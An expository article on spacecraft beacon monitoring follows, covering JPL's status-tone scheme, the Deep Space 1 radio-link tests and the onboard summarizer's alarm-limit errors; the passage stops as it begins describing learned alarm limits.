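# Status tones and summarized telemetry as oversight of distant vehicles

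## Why distant vehicles report a status instead of sending their data

A status tone, or beacon tone, is a radio signal at one of a few agreed frequencies, each standing for one message about a vehicle's health or its need for contact. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed this method in the 1990s for spacecraft whose operators could not afford to receive and read all the data. Software on the spacecraft examines the measurements, reduces them to a single status and transmits the matching tone. If the status indicates that the spacecraft needs help, a large antenna on Earth then receives a summary prepared by the same software. Some undersea vehicles send similarly reduced reports because power and bandwidth are scarce there too.

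Having a vehicle report a status instead of sending its data saves antenna time, staff and power, but operators then supervise the vehicle through reports whose content its own software has selected. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the software can recognize and what the operators would otherwise have received.

### How engineers watch a spacecraft

A spacecraft carries sensors for its temperatures, voltages, currents and tank pressures. Each measured quantity is a channel, and together the channels make up the engineering telemetry, the data about the vehicle's own condition. The spacecraft sends this telemetry to Earth during a pass, a scheduled period when a ground antenna receives data from one spacecraft or sends it commands. Software on the ground compares each channel with its alarm limits, the values beyond which a reading counts as abnormal. Engineers investigate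 any reading that crosses a limit. They also check readings within the limits, because a slow drift can reveal a coming failure before any limit is crossed.

Ground teams generally set the limits for the worst state a channel can reach, according to DeCoste, Finley and colleagues in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, JPL's report on its flight test of status tones. Limits that wide can hide a real problem.

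Nobody is watching a spacecraft between passes, and even during a pass its signal may take hours to arrive. Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, software that recognizes predefined faults and responds without waiting for the ground. If it cannot correct a fault, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a reduced state in which planned work stops and the vehicle waits for help. Swartwout and Kitts describe a simple case in *A Beacon Monitoring System*, the 35-pound Stanford University satellite SAPPHIRE. If the satellite's battery voltage drops sharply, its computer shuts off the instruments and cuts power use, and only an operator's command can restore normal work.

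Spacecraft software was already assessing spacecraft health before anyone proposed status tones. With the tones, operators now rely on that assessment to decide whether to look at the data.

### What the watching costs

In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues describe teams that collected data daily or several times a week and spent a great deal of time on it, although it usually showed that the spacecraft was working properly. Swartwout and Kitts put labor-intensive mission control at up to 60% of a program's total cost, but give no breakdown. NASA's accounting rules also require new missions to pay for antenna time. For Deep Space 1, the JPL spacecraft that carried the tone experiment, DeCoste and colleagues estimated the cost of two passes a week on a 34-meter antenna at about $29,200 every four weeks.

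Sending data gets harder with distance because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A probe ten times farther away delivers a hundredth of the power to the same dish. Its operators must then use a slower data rate, a larger dish or a stronger transmitter, and a stronger transmitter uses power that other equipment needs. Deep Space 1 had an electric engine, and its operators limited even the status tone to about half an hour at a time to save power for thrust.

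Few antennas are large enough to communicate with distant spacecraft. NASA's Deep Space Network has complexes in California, Spain and Australia, each with one 70-meter antenna and several smaller ones. According to *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA’s Growing Space Exploration Program*, an overview by NASA's inspector general, 14 antennas serve more than 40 missions, and it takes five of them to pick up Voyager 1's faint signal. Crewed flights take priority. Managers of all other missions negotiate the schedule months in advance, and over five years missions received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer hours than they had requested. In a 2023 audit, the inspector general found that demand at times exceeded supply by as much as 40%.

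In September 2025, operators at the network's California site damaged its 70-meter antenna by letting it rotate past its limits. In its account of the investigation, NASA (2026) expects repairs and upgrades to last until October 2028. A new 34-meter antenna at the same site, which NASA (2026) announced in August, began work on August 3. Howell (2026) reports in *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* that another will follow in Australia in 2029. NASA maintains that the 13 antennas left after the accident were meeting all tracking needs without interruption. This is easiest to reconcile with the shortfall the inspector general found if "needs" means the hours that schedulers grant, which can be well below the hours that missions want.

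Crewed flights add sudden peaks in demand for antenna time on NASA's Deep Space Network. Artemis I, the uncrewed rehearsal for them, used more than 900 hours in 25 days in 2022. That reduced or delayed data from the James Webb Space Telescope and the Mars rovers, according to Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026). The network coped better when astronauts flew on Artemis II in April 2026.

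Antenna time is scarce, as the designers assumed, and the inspector general expects demand to grow tenfold by early 2030. But these figures give less support to status tones as a remedy, because much of the load comes from crewed flights and from telescopes with enormous volumes of science data. A tone can't replace either kind of traffic, so it frees only the hours that missions spend on routine health checks.

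### A Pluto mission on a small budget

In the mid-1990s NASA was pursuing smaller, less expensive missions under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper". A flight to Pluto was hard to reconcile with this approach because the spacecraft would take years to get there and, for most of that time, have little to do except stay healthy. DeCoste and colleagues report that engineers conceived beacon monitoring to keep such a mission within NASA's budget. The earliest paper they list on it is *Beacon Monitoring Approach to Spacecraft Mission Operations*, which Jay Wyatt and John Carraway presented in 1995 at a symposium on cutting the cost of ground systems.

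The Air Force also studied the idea for military satellites, according to Swartwout and Kitts, who were building a version into SAPPHIRE. They hoped it would yield results sooner than the large government networks could. JPL tried the idea on Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. New Horizons, the Pluto mission launched in 2006, used a status tone during its long hibernation.

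### One cycle from tone to summary

Sue, Wyatt and colleagues, in *A New Approach in Spacecraft Monitoring*, a design paper from before the Deep Space 1 launch, follow the scheme through with colors for the messages. GREEN means that the ground need not respond. ORANGE calls for a pass within two weeks, YELLOW within one week and RED within two days. (Deep Space 1 flew with four comparable levels: nominal, interesting, important and urgent.)

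If the onboard software finds a problem that can wait a few days, it switches the tone from GREEN to YELLOW. It changes the tone at most once an hour so that the ground has time to detect each message, but it sends a RED immediately.

A monitoring station points at the spacecraft once a day for up to half an hour. For these stations, the designers considered new 8-meter dishes, which collect about one-eighteenth as much signal as a 34-meter antenna. That can be enough because the receiver only has to detect which of four frequencies is present, and it can add up the faint signal for up to 1,000 seconds before giving a result. If none of the four rises above a set threshold, the receiver reports "no signal", which is in effect a fifth message.

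A coordinating computer logs the YELLOW and alerts the staff. Sherwood and colleagues planned to use email for routine events, a pager for events needing prompt attention and perhaps a synthesized voice call for emergencies. Somebody has to acknowledge each alert. The computer also requests an eight-hour pass on a 34-meter antenna, and the schedulers find a slot, say, five days later. Meanwhile, the spacecraft keeps transmitting YELLOW because the design includes no acknowledgment from the ground. On the fifth day the large antenna sends a command, timed so that the reply will arrive at the start of the pass, and the spacecraft interrupts other work if necessary and transmits.

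The spacecraft sends down a summary that it makes onboard by selecting and condensing the stored data. On Deep Space 1, the summary began with an overview of events since the last contact. It then covered episodes, the periods when a channel was outside its limits, which the software recorded in more detail than the rest. Sparse snapshots of every channel filled the gaps. Engineers study the summary, send up a remedy if needed, and command the tone back to GREEN. A RED tone or a missing signal leads to a full investigation, which starts with a check of the ground equipment if the signal is missing.

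This process required a large antenna at a week's notice, which was not available in practice. DeCoste and colleagues conceded that the Deep Space 1 team would have to request each extra pass by hand, and that on-demand contact would be hard to introduce until the network changed its scheduling. Missions still negotiate their antenna time months ahead.

### Silence, false alarms and unlisted faults

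A nominal tone at an agreed time is a heartbeat signal. The vehicle sends it on schedule when all is well, so a missing tone is a warning, as when a hiker misses her nightly call home. With an alarm-only signal, the vehicle transmits only when it has found a problem, so silence normally means the vehicle is healthy, as with a smoke detector.

The planners of SIRTF, an infrared telescope that was to trail the Earth around the Sun, favored an alarm-only tone because a healthy telescope could keep observing without turning its antenna toward Earth. Listening for the tone every 2 hours would also cut the longest wait for news of a fault from 12 hours to 2. But Sherwood and colleagues noted that silence could mean either that the telescope was healthy or that it was too badly damaged to transmit.

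Operators also have to interpret heartbeats. A missing tone from Deep Space 1 could mean a breakdown, an antenna pointed away from Earth, or a beacon mode that was off. Operators therefore need to know how long ago the last tone came and what the earlier ones were.

A tone that arrives on time can still be wrong. It may be a false alarm, which reports trouble when nothing is wrong, or a missed fault, which is a good report when something is wrong. The onboard checks can recognize only some of the possible faults, and that share is called their coverage. A car with an oil pressure light but no tire sensors, for example, can warn the driver about low oil pressure but not about a flat tire. SAPPHIRE's designers expected its solar panels to weaken with age, which would eventually have triggered false alarms if the limits had been fixed at launch, so they made the limits adjustable from the ground.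 They also warned that a bad sensor line can cause either error. Wider limits reduce false alarms but increase missed faults.

Adding more tones would not reveal a fault that the vehicle's own checks missed, because those checks also select the tone. Operators need independent evidence, which is evidence about the vehicle's state that does not pass through its own health judgment. The strength, timing or frequency shift of the radio signal can provide it. If a spacecraft's engine has stopped, the spacecraft moves at a different speed from the one its navigators predicted, so its signal arrives at a slightly different frequency whichever message it carries. Deep Space 1's tones were poorly suited to this check because the oscillator that produced them drifted with temperature.

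An audit is a full-data check that operators make whether or not the vehicle has reported a problem. One example is a regular telemetry pass that operators keep on the schedule even when the vehicle has sent good tones for months.

### A request or a small report

The tone's designers, DeCoste and colleagues, warn against treating it as "just a little bit of telemetry", since anyone who does so will soon conclude that a little more would be better. They describe the tone as closer to a command sent from the spacecraft to the ground, which indicates how soon the operators should make contact. The spacecraft sends its data afterward, when people are needed.

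Swartwout and Kitts describe a beacon as mapping a very large set of vehicle states onto a short list of actions the ground might take. The right number of messages then depends on how many different responses the operators have ready, and states that call for the same response can share a message. SAPPHIRE had only two operating modes but four messages, because operators would recover from a computer reset, which wipes the memory, differently from a low battery.

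People also keep more of the judgment than "autonomy" suggests, because they write the table that links faults to tones and can change it. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a device reset, which might rate as urgent in the first weeks of a mission but only interesting a year later.

The argument fits three of the four tones. The fourth, the nominal tone, requests nothing. Operators take it to mean that the spacecraft is well, so they don't request its data. DeCoste and colleagues themselves write of transmitting "assurances" between telemetry passes. An assurance is a report, so it matters how often it is wrong. Swartwout and Kitts were franker about the risks of this arrangement. They wrote that beacon monitoring moves the authority to decide and changes who holds the information. When the full telemetry stream reaches the ground, a person can step in if the automatic checks go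 wrong. The onboard checks have to be better when less telemetry is sent. Swartwout and Kitts also foresaw that operators who seldom see data would gradually lose their knowledge of the spacecraft, and that an emergency tone after months of quiet would reach people under stress and out of practice.

### Compared with silence or with full telemetry

The other argument concerns risk. DeCoste and colleagues say that traditional operations were already disappearing because missions were cutting scheduled passes to save money. They grant that beacon operations look riskier at first glance, but a cheap tone provides contact in the gaps between passes, when there would otherwise be none.

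Status tones are useful for a spacecraft with an ion engine, which pushes very gently and has to run for much of the journey. Deep Space 1 could lose only a few weeks of thrust and still reach its target asteroid. Its safe mode, which the mission called standby mode, shut the engine down, and the team expected that it would eventually have only one telemetry pass a week. If the engine stopped just after a pass, nobody would know for about seven days, which would use up a good part of that margin. With a tone between passes, the team would find out within a few days.

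That reasoning is hard to fault when the alternative is no signal at all, as long as the onboard software detects the loss of thrust. Here it probably would, since fault protection triggered the standby mode, and the design tied every standby to the urgent tone. If an engine ran weakly without tripping any check, the tone would stay at nominal, and the operators would discover the problem at the next full pass, as they would have without a tone.

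The same tone provides less information than full telemetry. A telemetry pass on the same day would also have revealed the stopped engine, and it would have let engineers see the weak one. The designers list fewer contacts and smaller teams among the benefits, which makes it difficult to rely only on the first comparison. Their plan for Deep Space 1's extended mission included both cases. A half-hour tone would replace a four-hour midweek pass in which the ground received only a bare carrier signal, so operators would learn more in less time. But the team might also drop up to every other eight-hour telemetry pass. Engineers would then see the full data every two weeks instead of every week, and a fault that the onboard checks didn't cover could go unseen for twice as long.

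## Tests of the radio link that carries a status tone

Operators can act on a status only if they receive the tone that the spacecraft actually sent. JPL tested this link on Deep Space 1 from January to April 1999. DeCoste and colleagues define the four messages, and the absence of a tone, as follows:

| Message | Frequency | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | All functions work as expected, and the ground need not collect engineering telemetry | |
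| Interesting | 25 kHz | Something unusual but not pressing has happened; make contact when convenient | A device reset after a particle of radiation upset its electronics |
| Important | 30 kHz | Without contact within a certain time, the spacecraft could get worse or lose critical data | Memory almost full; failure of non-critical hardware |
| Urgent | 35 kHz | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone | Failure of the power distribution unit or the star tracker; a stuck engine gimbal |
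| No tone | | Beacon mode is off, the antenna points away from Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission | |

Unlike the colors in the earlier design, these definitions set no deadline in days. The vehicle carried software to send the urgent tone at every standby, but the team never enabled it.

### How the spacecraft makes a tone

The transponder, which handles the spacecraft's radio signals, transmits a steady wave called the carrier at about 8.4 GHz, in the X-band. To send "nominal", it shifts the carrier's phase between 90 degrees ahead and 90 degrees behind its unshifted position, in time with a 20 kHz square wave called the subcarrier. The two shifted positions are half a cycle apart, so the carrier in effect turns upside down 40,000 times a second.

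If F is the carrier frequency, θ the angle of the shift and q the square wave, which alternates between +1 and −1, the signal is

cos(2πFt + θq) = cos θ · cos(2πFt) − q · sin θ · sin(2πFt).

The first term is the plain carrier. When θ is 90 degrees, cos θ is zero, so the carrier vanishes and all the power moves to the second term, the carrier multiplied by the square wave. That product consists of a pair of tones 20 kHz above and below the carrier frequency, with weaker pairs at three times that distance, five times, and so on. The receiver uses only the innermost pair, which holds 8/π², about 81%, of the power. According to *Small Deep Space Transponder (SDST)*, the test report on this unit, the setting chosen for the tones left less than 1% of the power in the carrier.

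Each status tone consists of two frequencies a fixed distance apart: 40 kHz for nominal, 50 for interesting, 60 for important and 70 for urgent. That distance stays the same even if the carrier frequency is wrong. JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, a description for the public, compares each tone to a single note on a musical instrument, but a musical interval would be a closer comparison.

A link that carries a tone can't carry telemetry at the same time. But Deep Space 1 had a second transmitter in the higher-frequency Ka-band, so it could send a tone on one link and telemetry on the other.

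### How the receiver finds it

Engineers measure the strength of such a signal in dB-Hz. Noise in a receiver spreads over all frequencies, so they compare the signal's total power with the noise power in a slice one hertz wide. At 0 dB-Hz the two are equal. At 10 dB-Hz the signal is ten times as strong as the noise in that slice, and at 20 dB-Hz it is a hundred times as strong.

The design goal was reliable detection at 0 dB-Hz after 1,000 seconds of listening. The transponder needs about 26 dB-Hz, or roughly 400 times as much power, to receive its slowest commands from Earth, at 8 bits per second.

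The receiving station shifts the signal to a lower frequency and records it. Mobility Engineering's *Software for Detecting Tones in Beacon Monitoring* (2001) describes nine recorded bands, one around the expected carrier and one around each of the eight possible tones. The detector then cuts the recording into pieces of about a second and computes a Fourier transform of each piece, which gives the power at one-hertz steps. For each message, it adds the power at frequencies separated by that message's spacing, such as 40 kHz for nominal.

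In a single second, a tone at 0 dB-Hz is lost among random peaks of noise. The detector therefore adds the spectra from many seconds. The tone builds up because it appears at the same frequency in each spectrum, while the noise peaks fall at different frequencies. The scatter of the averaged noise shrinks with the square root of the number of spectra, to about 3% of the noise level after a thousand.

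Adding successive spectra works only if the tone stays at the same frequency, and the tones drifted because the transponder took their frequency from an inexpensive auxiliary oscillator. The detector corrects for this by trying a range of drift rates. For each rate, it shifts the spectra to cancel the drift and adds them, then keeps the rate that gives the largest sum. *Efficient detection of a CW signal with a linear frequency drift* applies the same idea to signals such as Voyager's. Sue and colleagues estimated that the correction loses about 1 dB over 100 seconds.

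A conventional receiver would instead follow the phase of the carrier, but doing so for 1,000 seconds would take a far steadier oscillator. Sue and colleagues calculated that with the actual oscillator, a conventional receiver would need about 15 dB-Hz, roughly 30 times the power the tone detector was designed to need.

Four detectors, one for each message, run in parallel. The receiver takes the strongest output and reports "no signal" if it is below the threshold. Each mission sets the threshold according to how often it will tolerate a false detection, in which the receiver mistakes noise for a tone. Unlike a false alarm, a false detection can hide a failure, because noise that resembles the nominal tone makes the receiver report good health from a spacecraft that may have stopped transmitting.

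### Ground tests before the flight

Before launch, engineers fed the detector tones from an engineering model of the transponder and later from the flight unit, which was in a thermal vacuum chamber, and the detector recognized them. DeCoste and colleagues then ran two demonstrations of automatic detection, in which a computer predicted the frequency and triggered the detector. The detector found simulated tones at 7 dB-Hz in 10 seconds, with a false-detection probability of 0.01.

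With that threshold, a receiver listening once a day to a silent spacecraft would falsely detect a tone about once every hundred days. If noise is equally likely to be mistaken for each of the four messages, the chance of a false "nominal" on any one day is about 1 in 400, and the next day's session would very probably correct it.

A signal of 7 dB-Hz is five times as strong as the design goal, but the detector had a hundredth of the listening time. By the square-root rule, listening a hundred times longer should reduce the required power about tenfold, to roughly −3 dB-Hz. The goal therefore looks attainable, with about 3 dB to spare for drift correction and other losses. This is an extrapolation, however, because no published flight result includes a 1,000-second detection.

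### The flight passes

The team received the tones at DSS 13, a 34-meter research antenna at Goldstone, California. The team had planned to use a neighboring antenna that supported automatic operation, but JPL moved the experiment to DSS 13, and full automation was no longer an objective.

For the first pass, the team commanded the transponder directly and bypassed the beacon software. Later passes mostly used a list of tones that people had written into the spacecraft's command sequence. On the first three calibration passes, the staff at the receiver did not know which tones to expect. The results were as follows, with the error in the predicted carrier frequency:

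| Date (1999) | Tones sent (kHz) | Error (kHz) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 6 | 20, 30, 25, 35 | −4.25 | All found, after a 20-second correction for spacecraft time |
| February 4 | 35, 20 | −1.98 | Both found, at reduced strength |
| March 3 | 35, 20 | 1.25 | Several weak detections; wind and computer trouble cut the pass short |
| March 18 | 30, 20, 25, 35 | 4.4 | Found after a frequency correction |
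| March 24 | not listed | 4.5 | Tones found at the wrong frequencies |
| April 7 | 20, 25, 30, 30 | 5.0 | Found |
| April 13 | 25 from the flight software; then 20, 25, 30, 35 | 5.5 | Found |
| April 19 | none (Ka-band) | 0 | The command sequence never reached the spacecraft |
| April 20 | 25 from the flight software | 6.0 | Found |
| April 26 | 20, 25, 30, 35 (Ka-band) | 9.9 | Found, for the sequence that ran |
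| April 27 | 25 from the flight software | 6.9 | Found |

The receiver could evidently tell the four tones apart, but how reliably it did so is less certain. The team had aimed for a detection probability of at least 95%, and the list contains about thirty tones. Establishing that figure with the usual statistical confidence takes 59 correct detections in a row, so even a perfect score on thirty would not be enough.

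The two reports also disagree about whether there was a beacon experiment in the Ka-band. *Small Deep Space Transponder (SDST)* states that there was none, whereas DeCoste and colleagues list the April 26 pass with a signal strength of 4.5 dB and a frequency error. An entry that specific is hard to explain unless the pass took place. The lowest signal level in the transponder report is also 4.5 dB.

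### Weak signals from a nearby spacecraft

A link for a Pluto mission has to work with very faint signals, but Deep Space 1 was still close to Earth. Judging by the power and noise measurements in *Small Deep Space Transponder (SDST)*, its carrier alone reached the large antennas at about 50 dB-Hz in January, which is 100,000 times the design goal.

The team weakened the tones by reducing the phase shift from 90 degrees to between 1.7 and 6.8 degrees. At 1.7 degrees, less than a thousandth of the power goes into the tones. On March 3 the detector found one tone at 8.8 dB-Hz in 10 seconds and another at 4.2 dB-Hz in 15 seconds. This met the weak-signal test's target of 5 to 10 dB-Hz, but the fainter tone was still about 2.6 times as strong as the design goal.

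Another reason for caution is that the tests kept a strong carrier. A spacecraft near Pluto that sent only a status tone would give the receiver two faint tones and no carrier. The tests imitated the faint tones, but with so small a phase shift, almost all the power stays in the carrier, which shows the staff where to look for the tones. On April 13 and April 20, the staff needed to see the carrier before the spacecraft suppressed it, because otherwise they could not have corrected the frequency.

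JPL publicly describes the tones as easy to detect "with low cost receivers and small antennas". The flight passes give this claim limited support because they used a 34-meter antenna and people adjusted the frequency by hand. But the results at low power suggest that a smaller dish could have received the full-strength tones from Deep Space 1 at that distance.

### Wrong frequencies and missed passes

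The designers had assumed the carrier would be within 2 kHz of its predicted frequency, but on most passes the error was more than 4 kHz. Neighboring tones are only 5 kHz apart, so an error this large can put a tone in the frequency range assigned to a different message.

On March 24, the frequency prediction was wrong by 4.5 kHz and nobody entered a correction, so the tones arrived at the wrong frequencies. If the spacecraft sent "nominal" and the whole signal was 4.5 kHz too high, the upper tone would appear 24.5 kHz above the expected carrier, within the band for "interesting", and the lower tone would appear 15.5 kHz below it, outside every band. A detector that only adds the power in each message's two bands would then find half the signal under "interesting" and none under "nominal". DeCoste and colleagues don't say whether the detector reported a wrong message that day. Requiring both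 tones of a pair to be present would guard against this mistake but make the detector somewhat less sensitive.

From March 18 to April 27, the X-band error grew from 4.4 to 6.9 kHz. It grew by less than 1 kHz from each pass to the next, so the previous error would have been a good estimate of the new one. For automatic operation, DeCoste and colleagues suggest that the station either record at least three times the bandwidth or predict the frequency from the oscillator's temperature.

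Other failures were unrelated to the signal. On March 3 the antenna's computers went down and high wind stopped the antenna several times. On April 19 the spacecraft's navigation processing ran longer than planned, so the Ka-band tone commands were never sent to the spacecraft. On one occasion the spacecraft began sending tones before it had risen above the horizon at Goldstone, and on another the mission canceled a pass because the spacecraft was busy. The station also turned out to need 45 minutes of preparation instead of 30.

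DeCoste and colleagues treat these as contingencies that future plans should allow for, which is reasonable for an experiment. In routine use, however, each of them could cause a missing tone and so trigger a full investigation. If they remained as common as they were in those four months, most investigations would find only a weather problem or a scheduling error, and operators might become slow to respond to missing tones.

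### Drift after a turn

Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (1999) report in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* that the spacecraft photographed asteroids against the stars about once a week to work out its position. It had to turn to take these photographs, which changed the temperature of its oscillator. The oscillator's frequency shifted by more than 200 Hz for every degree Celsius.

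In the laboratory, Sue and colleagues measured a drift of at most 0.05 Hz per second, using a spare transponder from the Galileo mission. After an optical-navigation turn, the drift on Deep Space 1 could exceed 6 Hz per second, 120 times the laboratory maximum. At that rate, the tone would smear across six one-hertz steps during a one-second transform. Shifting the spectra to align them can't correct this, because the smearing happens within each spectrum. Over 1,000 seconds the tone would move by 6 kHz, more than the frequency gap to the next message. The detector could still pick up a strong tone, but a weak one would be beyond its limits.

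The transponder took about four hours to settle after such a turn. Sherwood and colleagues recommend waiting that long before a tone pass, which they consider the simplest and cheapest solution. Waiting should work well for turns that the operators have planned, but faults are unplanned. A spacecraft that has just entered standby mode may have turned or switched off equipment, either of which can change its temperature. The urgent tone could therefore be hardest to detect in the first hours after a fault, when it matters most. The flight tests did not cover that case.

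### A clock error that the tones revealed

During one pass, the staff noticed that the tones did not switch at the predicted times. The Deep Space 1 team investigated and found an error of 18 to 19 seconds in the conversion between the spacecraft's clock and calendar time. DeCoste and colleagues don't name the pass, but January 6, with its 20-second correction, is consistent with their account.

The staff had independent evidence about the clock because they timed the frequency change on Earth. Ordinary telemetry might have revealed less, because its time stamps presumably went through the same faulty conversion.

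The staff could make this comparison because they had a timetable of several switches within one pass. In routine use, a healthy spacecraft sends the same tone for weeks, so operators could time only the start and end of each transmission. Those times would have to follow a strict schedule, and somebody would have to compare them with the prediction even when the message was "nominal".

### Three passes with the same tone

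On April 13, 20 and 27, the flight software set the tone by comparing channels with their alarm limits. The engineer at the receiver did not know the tone in advance and emailed the result to the rest of the team. All three times, the detector found 25 kHz, the "interesting" message.

All three passes produced the same tone, which is weaker evidence than three different tones would have been. After the first pass, anyone at the receiver could have guessed the next tone. The transponder also used a 25 kHz subcarrier for some of its ordinary telemetry, so a leftover setting could have been mistaken for a successful test. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, but a pass with a different tone would have ruled it out.

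The team had tested the software and the transponder separately for the remaining messages. On February 26 it commanded the beacon software through all four levels and confirmed each in ordinary telemetry, without using the detector. On other days the transponder sent all four tones from a command list. "Interesting" was the only message for which a single pass tested the software's selection, the radio and the detector together. The team never received a nominal or urgent tone that the software had selected, although a healthy spacecraft would send the nominal tone most of the time.

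JPL declared the technology fully validated in July 1999. This was fair under the plan agreed with the mission, which required only a single tone pass to demonstrate tone selection. But a mission would want to know more than this validation covered before giving up telemetry passes.

More passes could have closed these gaps, but they would only have tested whether the tone received on Earth matched the level set on board. If the software had set "nominal" by mistake and the detector had found the 20 kHz tone, the team would have recorded a success.

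## The Deep Space 1 test of onboard health judgement and summaries

On Deep Space 1, a program called the summarizer compared the spacecraft's readings with alarm limits. The result set the tone to nominal, interesting or important and determined which data the engineers would later receive in detail. JPL's engineers switched the summarizer on in February 1999 and were still correcting its limits in September. Their report, by DeCoste and colleagues, describes the errors. NASA's Planetary Data System archives it with the mission overview by Rayman and colleagues.

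### Limits that depend on the activity

The summarizer could read the engineering data once a second. The program had about 3,000 lines, and each run took around 30 milliseconds. It monitored 76 channels: 35 temperatures, 22 power readings, 8 readings from attitude control (the system that points the spacecraft), 6 from the radio and 5 others.

For each channel, the summarizer also calculated the highest, lowest and average values, the rate of change, and how fast that rate was changing. Engineers could set limits on these results too, so a temperature that climbed too quickly could trigger an alarm while it was still within its normal range.

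Judging by their published names, none of the 76 channels measured the ion engine directly. The only propulsion channel measured pressure in the hydrazine tank, which supplied the small thrusters. The engine could draw up to 2.5 kilowatts from the solar panels, so a complete stop would probably have shown up in the power readings, but a slight loss of thrust would have been much harder to detect there.

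The same reading can be normal during one activity and alarming during another. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of the spacecraft's turn rate, which should be low during cruise and higher during a maneuver. The summarizer therefore identified which of five activities was under way (cruise, downlink, ion thrusting, maneuver or standby) and then applied the limits for that activity. It treated the activities as mutually exclusive.

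The designers wanted separate limits for each activity instead of limits set for the worst case, but this multiplies the work. With 76 channels, five activities, and an upper and a lower limit for each, a complete table has 760 entries, not counting limits on rates of change. When the team asked the spacecraft's engineers for limits, they generally supplied one set and asked the team to use it for every activity. DeCoste and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity with the method and recommend introducing flight teams to it early in a mission's design. The size of the table may have been as much of an obstacle.

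### What the summary contained

When a reading crossed a limit, the summarizer opened an episode. It retrieved recent data on that channel and on others that might be connected with the problem, and it kept recording until shortly after the reading returned to normal. The spacecraft then sent the parts of the summary in this order:

| Part | Contents | When the software recorded it |
|---|---|---|
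| Overview | Number of limit crossings, history of activities and tones, statistics on each channel that went out of limits | As events occurred |
| Episodes | Readings from before, during and after each limit crossing | When a channel crossed a limit |
| Snapshots | One reading of every channel and every calculated value | At regular intervals, such as 15 minutes |
| Requested data | Detailed readings of events that engineers knew about in advance, such as a maneuver | At times the engineers chose |

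The summaries were meant to fit all the relevant data into a single pass of four to eight hours. Missions then being planned to Europa and Pluto were expected to send home only about 5% of their engineering data, so their engineers would have depended heavily on the data selected onboard.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the same limits control both the tone and the detail in the summary. If a fault never pushes a reading past its limit, the tone does not change, and engineers get only one reading every 15 minutes from the affected channel. That leaves them little data to work with if they later suspect a problem.

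In the version that flew in 1999, each episode held only ten samples, taken two minutes apart. The team chose the long gap so that a channel that kept crossing its limit could not fill the telemetry buffer, the memory for data waiting to be sent. For the extended mission, they planned 20 samples at six-second intervals and a cap on the number of episodes any one channel could record.

The new setting would have shown brief events much better, but the record would have covered about two minutes instead of twenty. With the cap, a channel that had used up its quota on false alarms would leave no detailed record when something really went wrong.

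### Wrong units and negative readings

JPL redesigned the spacecraft's software about 18 months before launch, which left too little time for testing. Before launch, the team checked only that the beacon software did not interfere with anything else. After launch, they found faults that kept the beacon software from starting and had to wait for a new software load in February 1999.

The team first turned on the summarizer on February 19. They had set each limit just outside the range of values seen since launch, so hardly any channel should have raised an alarm, but several did almost immediately. The limits were in engineering units, such as degrees or volts, while the spacecraft stored much of its data as raw sensor numbers. For example, if a sensor represents 20 degrees as 140, limits of 10 and 30 degrees make a normal temperature look far too high. They switched the summarizer off after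 several hours and rewrote the limits.

On March 8 they tried again. Fewer channels raised alarms, but some sensors now showed negative values, which was impossible because these sensors produce eight-bit numbers from 0 to 255. The software that stored the data treated them as signed numbers, which run from −128 to 127. Readings up to 127 came out correctly, but every reading from 128 upward came out 256 too low, so 255 became −1.

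The team worked around this for channels whose limits were both 128 or higher by subtracting 256 from each limit. Limits of 150 and 200 became −106 and −56, so a true reading of 180, stored as −76, correctly fell between them.

This didn't work if one limit was below 128 and the other above it. Suppose a channel should stay between 100 and 150. Its acceptable readings are stored as two separate groups, 100 to 127 and −128 to −106. A single pair of limits that includes both groups has to run from −128 to 127, which accepts every possible reading. Channels like this had no usable alarm until the team installed a corrected version of the software on June 15.

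The error was in the data store, and the summarizer's comparison worked as designed. A fault anywhere between the sensor and the check can therefore make a vehicle's health report wrong. The engineers noticed this conversion error because it produced impossible values, and they might have missed one that produced plausible values.

After a third start on March 22, the software ran properly, but several temperature channels went out of limits. Deep Space 1 was cooling as it moved away from the Sun, as expected. The limits came from the first months of the flight, when the spacecraft had been closer to the Sun, so the team had to change them. Each change meant resending the whole file of limits, even if only one number was different, which could take several minutes over the spacecraft's small antenna.

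During the three April passes with software-selected tones, the sign error was still uncorrected on some channels and the team was adjusting limits for noisy ones. DeCoste and colleagues don't say which channel produced the "interesting" tone each time, so each tone may have reflected a genuine event or a false alarm.

### False alarms and events the ground had missed

The June version used limits that the spacecraft's engineers had supplied, but it still raised false alarms. Many came from turns for optical navigation, which changed how sunlight fell on the spacecraft and moved temperature and power readings outside their usual ranges. The engineers confirmed that these readings were abnormal but expected.

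The summarizer had looser limits for maneuvers, but it applied them only when the thrusters were firing to change the spacecraft's speed. In early September the team extended the definition of a maneuver to include every turn and the settling time afterward. This should have removed most of these false alarms, but the looser limits then applied for more of each week, so a real power or heating fault during a turn was less likely to raise an alarm.

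Other alarms occurred because the summarizer sampled the sensors once a second, much more often than the spacecraft sent readings to Earth, and picked up brief excursions that the engineers had never seen in their telemetry. The team confirmed that these were real by comparing them with the most extreme values that the spacecraft's fault protection had separately recorded from the same sensors.

DeCoste and colleagues list these excursions among the causes of false alarms. The readings had crossed their limits, but nothing was wrong with the spacecraft. The engineers had probably based the limits on sparser data that missed the peaks. If the ground receives one reading a minute, it has only a one-in-twelve chance of catching a five-second peak, whereas a check every second will catch it.

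This favors onboard checking, because what engineers call full telemetry is only a sample, and software on the spacecraft can examine data that would never reach the ground under either system. But the episode records could not pass on that data in full. Their samples were two minutes apart, so engineers could learn that a peak had occurred but could hardly see its shape.

The software had a single setting for how long a reading must stay outside its limit before an episode begins. The flight team also wanted to set this delay separately for each limit. A longer delay would suit a noisy temperature sensor, while a short one might be better for a battery current that can do damage within seconds.

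### Alarm limits learned from normal data

The project also tested a way of setting limits without asking an expert for each one. A conventional alarm checks whether a reading x lies between two fixed numbers:

a ≤ x ≤ b.

ELMER, short for Envelope Learning and Monitoring using Error Relaxation, replaces the numbers with two functions:

L(z) ≤ x ≤ H(z).

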